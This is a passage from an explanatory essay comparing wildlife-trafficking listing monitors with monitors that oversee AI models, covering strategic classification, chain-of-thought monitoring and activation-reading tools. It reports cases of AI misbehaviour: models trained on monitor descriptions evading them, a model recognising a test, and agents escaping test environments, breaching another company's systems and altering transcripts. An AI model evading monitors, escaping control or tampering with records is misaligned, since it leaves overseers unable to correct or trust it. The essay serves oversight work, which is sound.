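In at least one practical test, on review spam from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the method had only a rough estimate of the effort gaming took. But they also proved that without restrictions on how that effort varies, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient method exists. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies the harder situation in which the designer doesn't know how much effort gaming takes and the amount differs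 from one party to the next. Overseers of AI are in roughly that position, because nobody knows how much effort each change in a model's behaviour takes.

Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that details can leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models this by having the other party estimate the hidden classifier from the examples it can see. Sellers have such examples because they see which of their listings disappear.

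People who misuse an AI model are much like marketplace sellers, since they see refusals and can try something else. The model's own behaviour, by contrast, changes mainly when its developer trains it. If training rewards a model for not setting off a monitor, the model may behave better or may misbehave in ways the monitor misses, and the number of alerts falls in both cases. Unlike a marketplace, which can't stop sellers from learning from removals, a developer can keep the monitor's alerts out of training.

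It is harder to keep everything people have written about monitors out of a model's training data. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that training models on descriptions of monitors or evaluation design causes them to evade monitors and score as safer on benchmarks.

The timing of changes also differs. TRAFFIC found a new Chinese search term for ivory about every seven weeks, as sellers changed their language one by one. A new version of a model changes every copy at once, so a monitor needs a new test with each release. The people using the model, however, may change their tactics at any time.

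Developers can also test their own classifiers by simulating attempts to evade them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the company's goal of finding weaknesses in its classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them. Anthropic declared the goal met in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with its reward programmes for biological weapons classifiers. Wildlife groups rely on volunteers to find such weaknesses. They could test their classifiers on disguised listings written by an LLM, but they wouldn't know whether real dealers write that way.

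### Sellers need customers

The biggest difference between ivory sellers and AI systems that misbehave is probably that sellers need buyers to find them, which limits how obscure their code words can be, while an AI system doesn't need strangers to understand it.

The closest equivalent is a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*. Models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, which a monitor can read. As long as a model needs those steps for a difficult task, hiding them makes the task harder, just as concealment makes it harder for the seller to reach buyers.

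Models seem to need written reasoning less than they did. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both changes make a monitor that depends on what the model writes less reliable, though neither result shows a model hiding anything.

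Teams of agents are a partial exception. They have to leave messages that other agents can use, and investigators can read those too.

### Logs, reruns and internal activity

Overseers of AI can see much more than wildlife monitors can. A marketplace crawl can't follow a seller and buyer into private messages, but a developer can record everything an agent reads, writes and does. The developer can also put the same model in the same situation a hundred times and count how often it misbehaves, a test that wildlife monitors can't run on traders. The May and June highlights report that replaying real conversations and simulating deployments measures misbehaviour more accurately.

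Developers can also examine what happens inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for training one model to turn another's *activations* (the numbers it computes while working) into a text description. A second model has to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain about the activations. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

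A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation, because the training doesn't directly reward accuracy or clarity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying tools that inspect activations directly has become more urgent because monitors can learn less from a model's writing than before. No wildlife detector has a comparable tool. The closest might be the X-ray test for lizards, which also needs a second source of evidence.

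This access is useful only if somebody uses it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its usual monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that the monitor wasn't running.

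Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. They couldn't rerun the main model because it was no longer available, and Henry found no sign in the reports that anyone had examined its internal activity. METR also found that agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out having missed more skilful ones.

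Failing to run the monitor leaves a gap like the one in wildlife crawls, which never reach the Facebook groups where much of the trade takes place. monika_j and Hobbhahn want outside evaluators to check a developer's claims that its monitors work, deserve trust, and cover every internal use.

### What a miss costs

A missed parrot listing usually means one parrot gets sold. Most misses by an AI that monitors other AI systems are minor too, but a few could be far worse, as the Hugging Face breach suggests. If a miss does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to act on any case with more than a 0.1% chance of being real. That threshold would be far too low for removing listings, since nearly every affected seller might be innocent, but it can be sensible for an AI agent if acting means pausing it for a few minutes while another model checks.

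Catching one AI model can also reveal more than catching one trafficker. Finding an ivory seller on eBay reveals little about the next, but copies of a model share the same weights, so one clear case of sabotage is a reason to investigate them all. A monitor with only a 10% chance of catching each attempt would have about an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰), if its misses were independent. But a monitor that can't recognize this kind of sabotage could miss all 20, and even if it catches a later attempt, the first may already have done serious harm.
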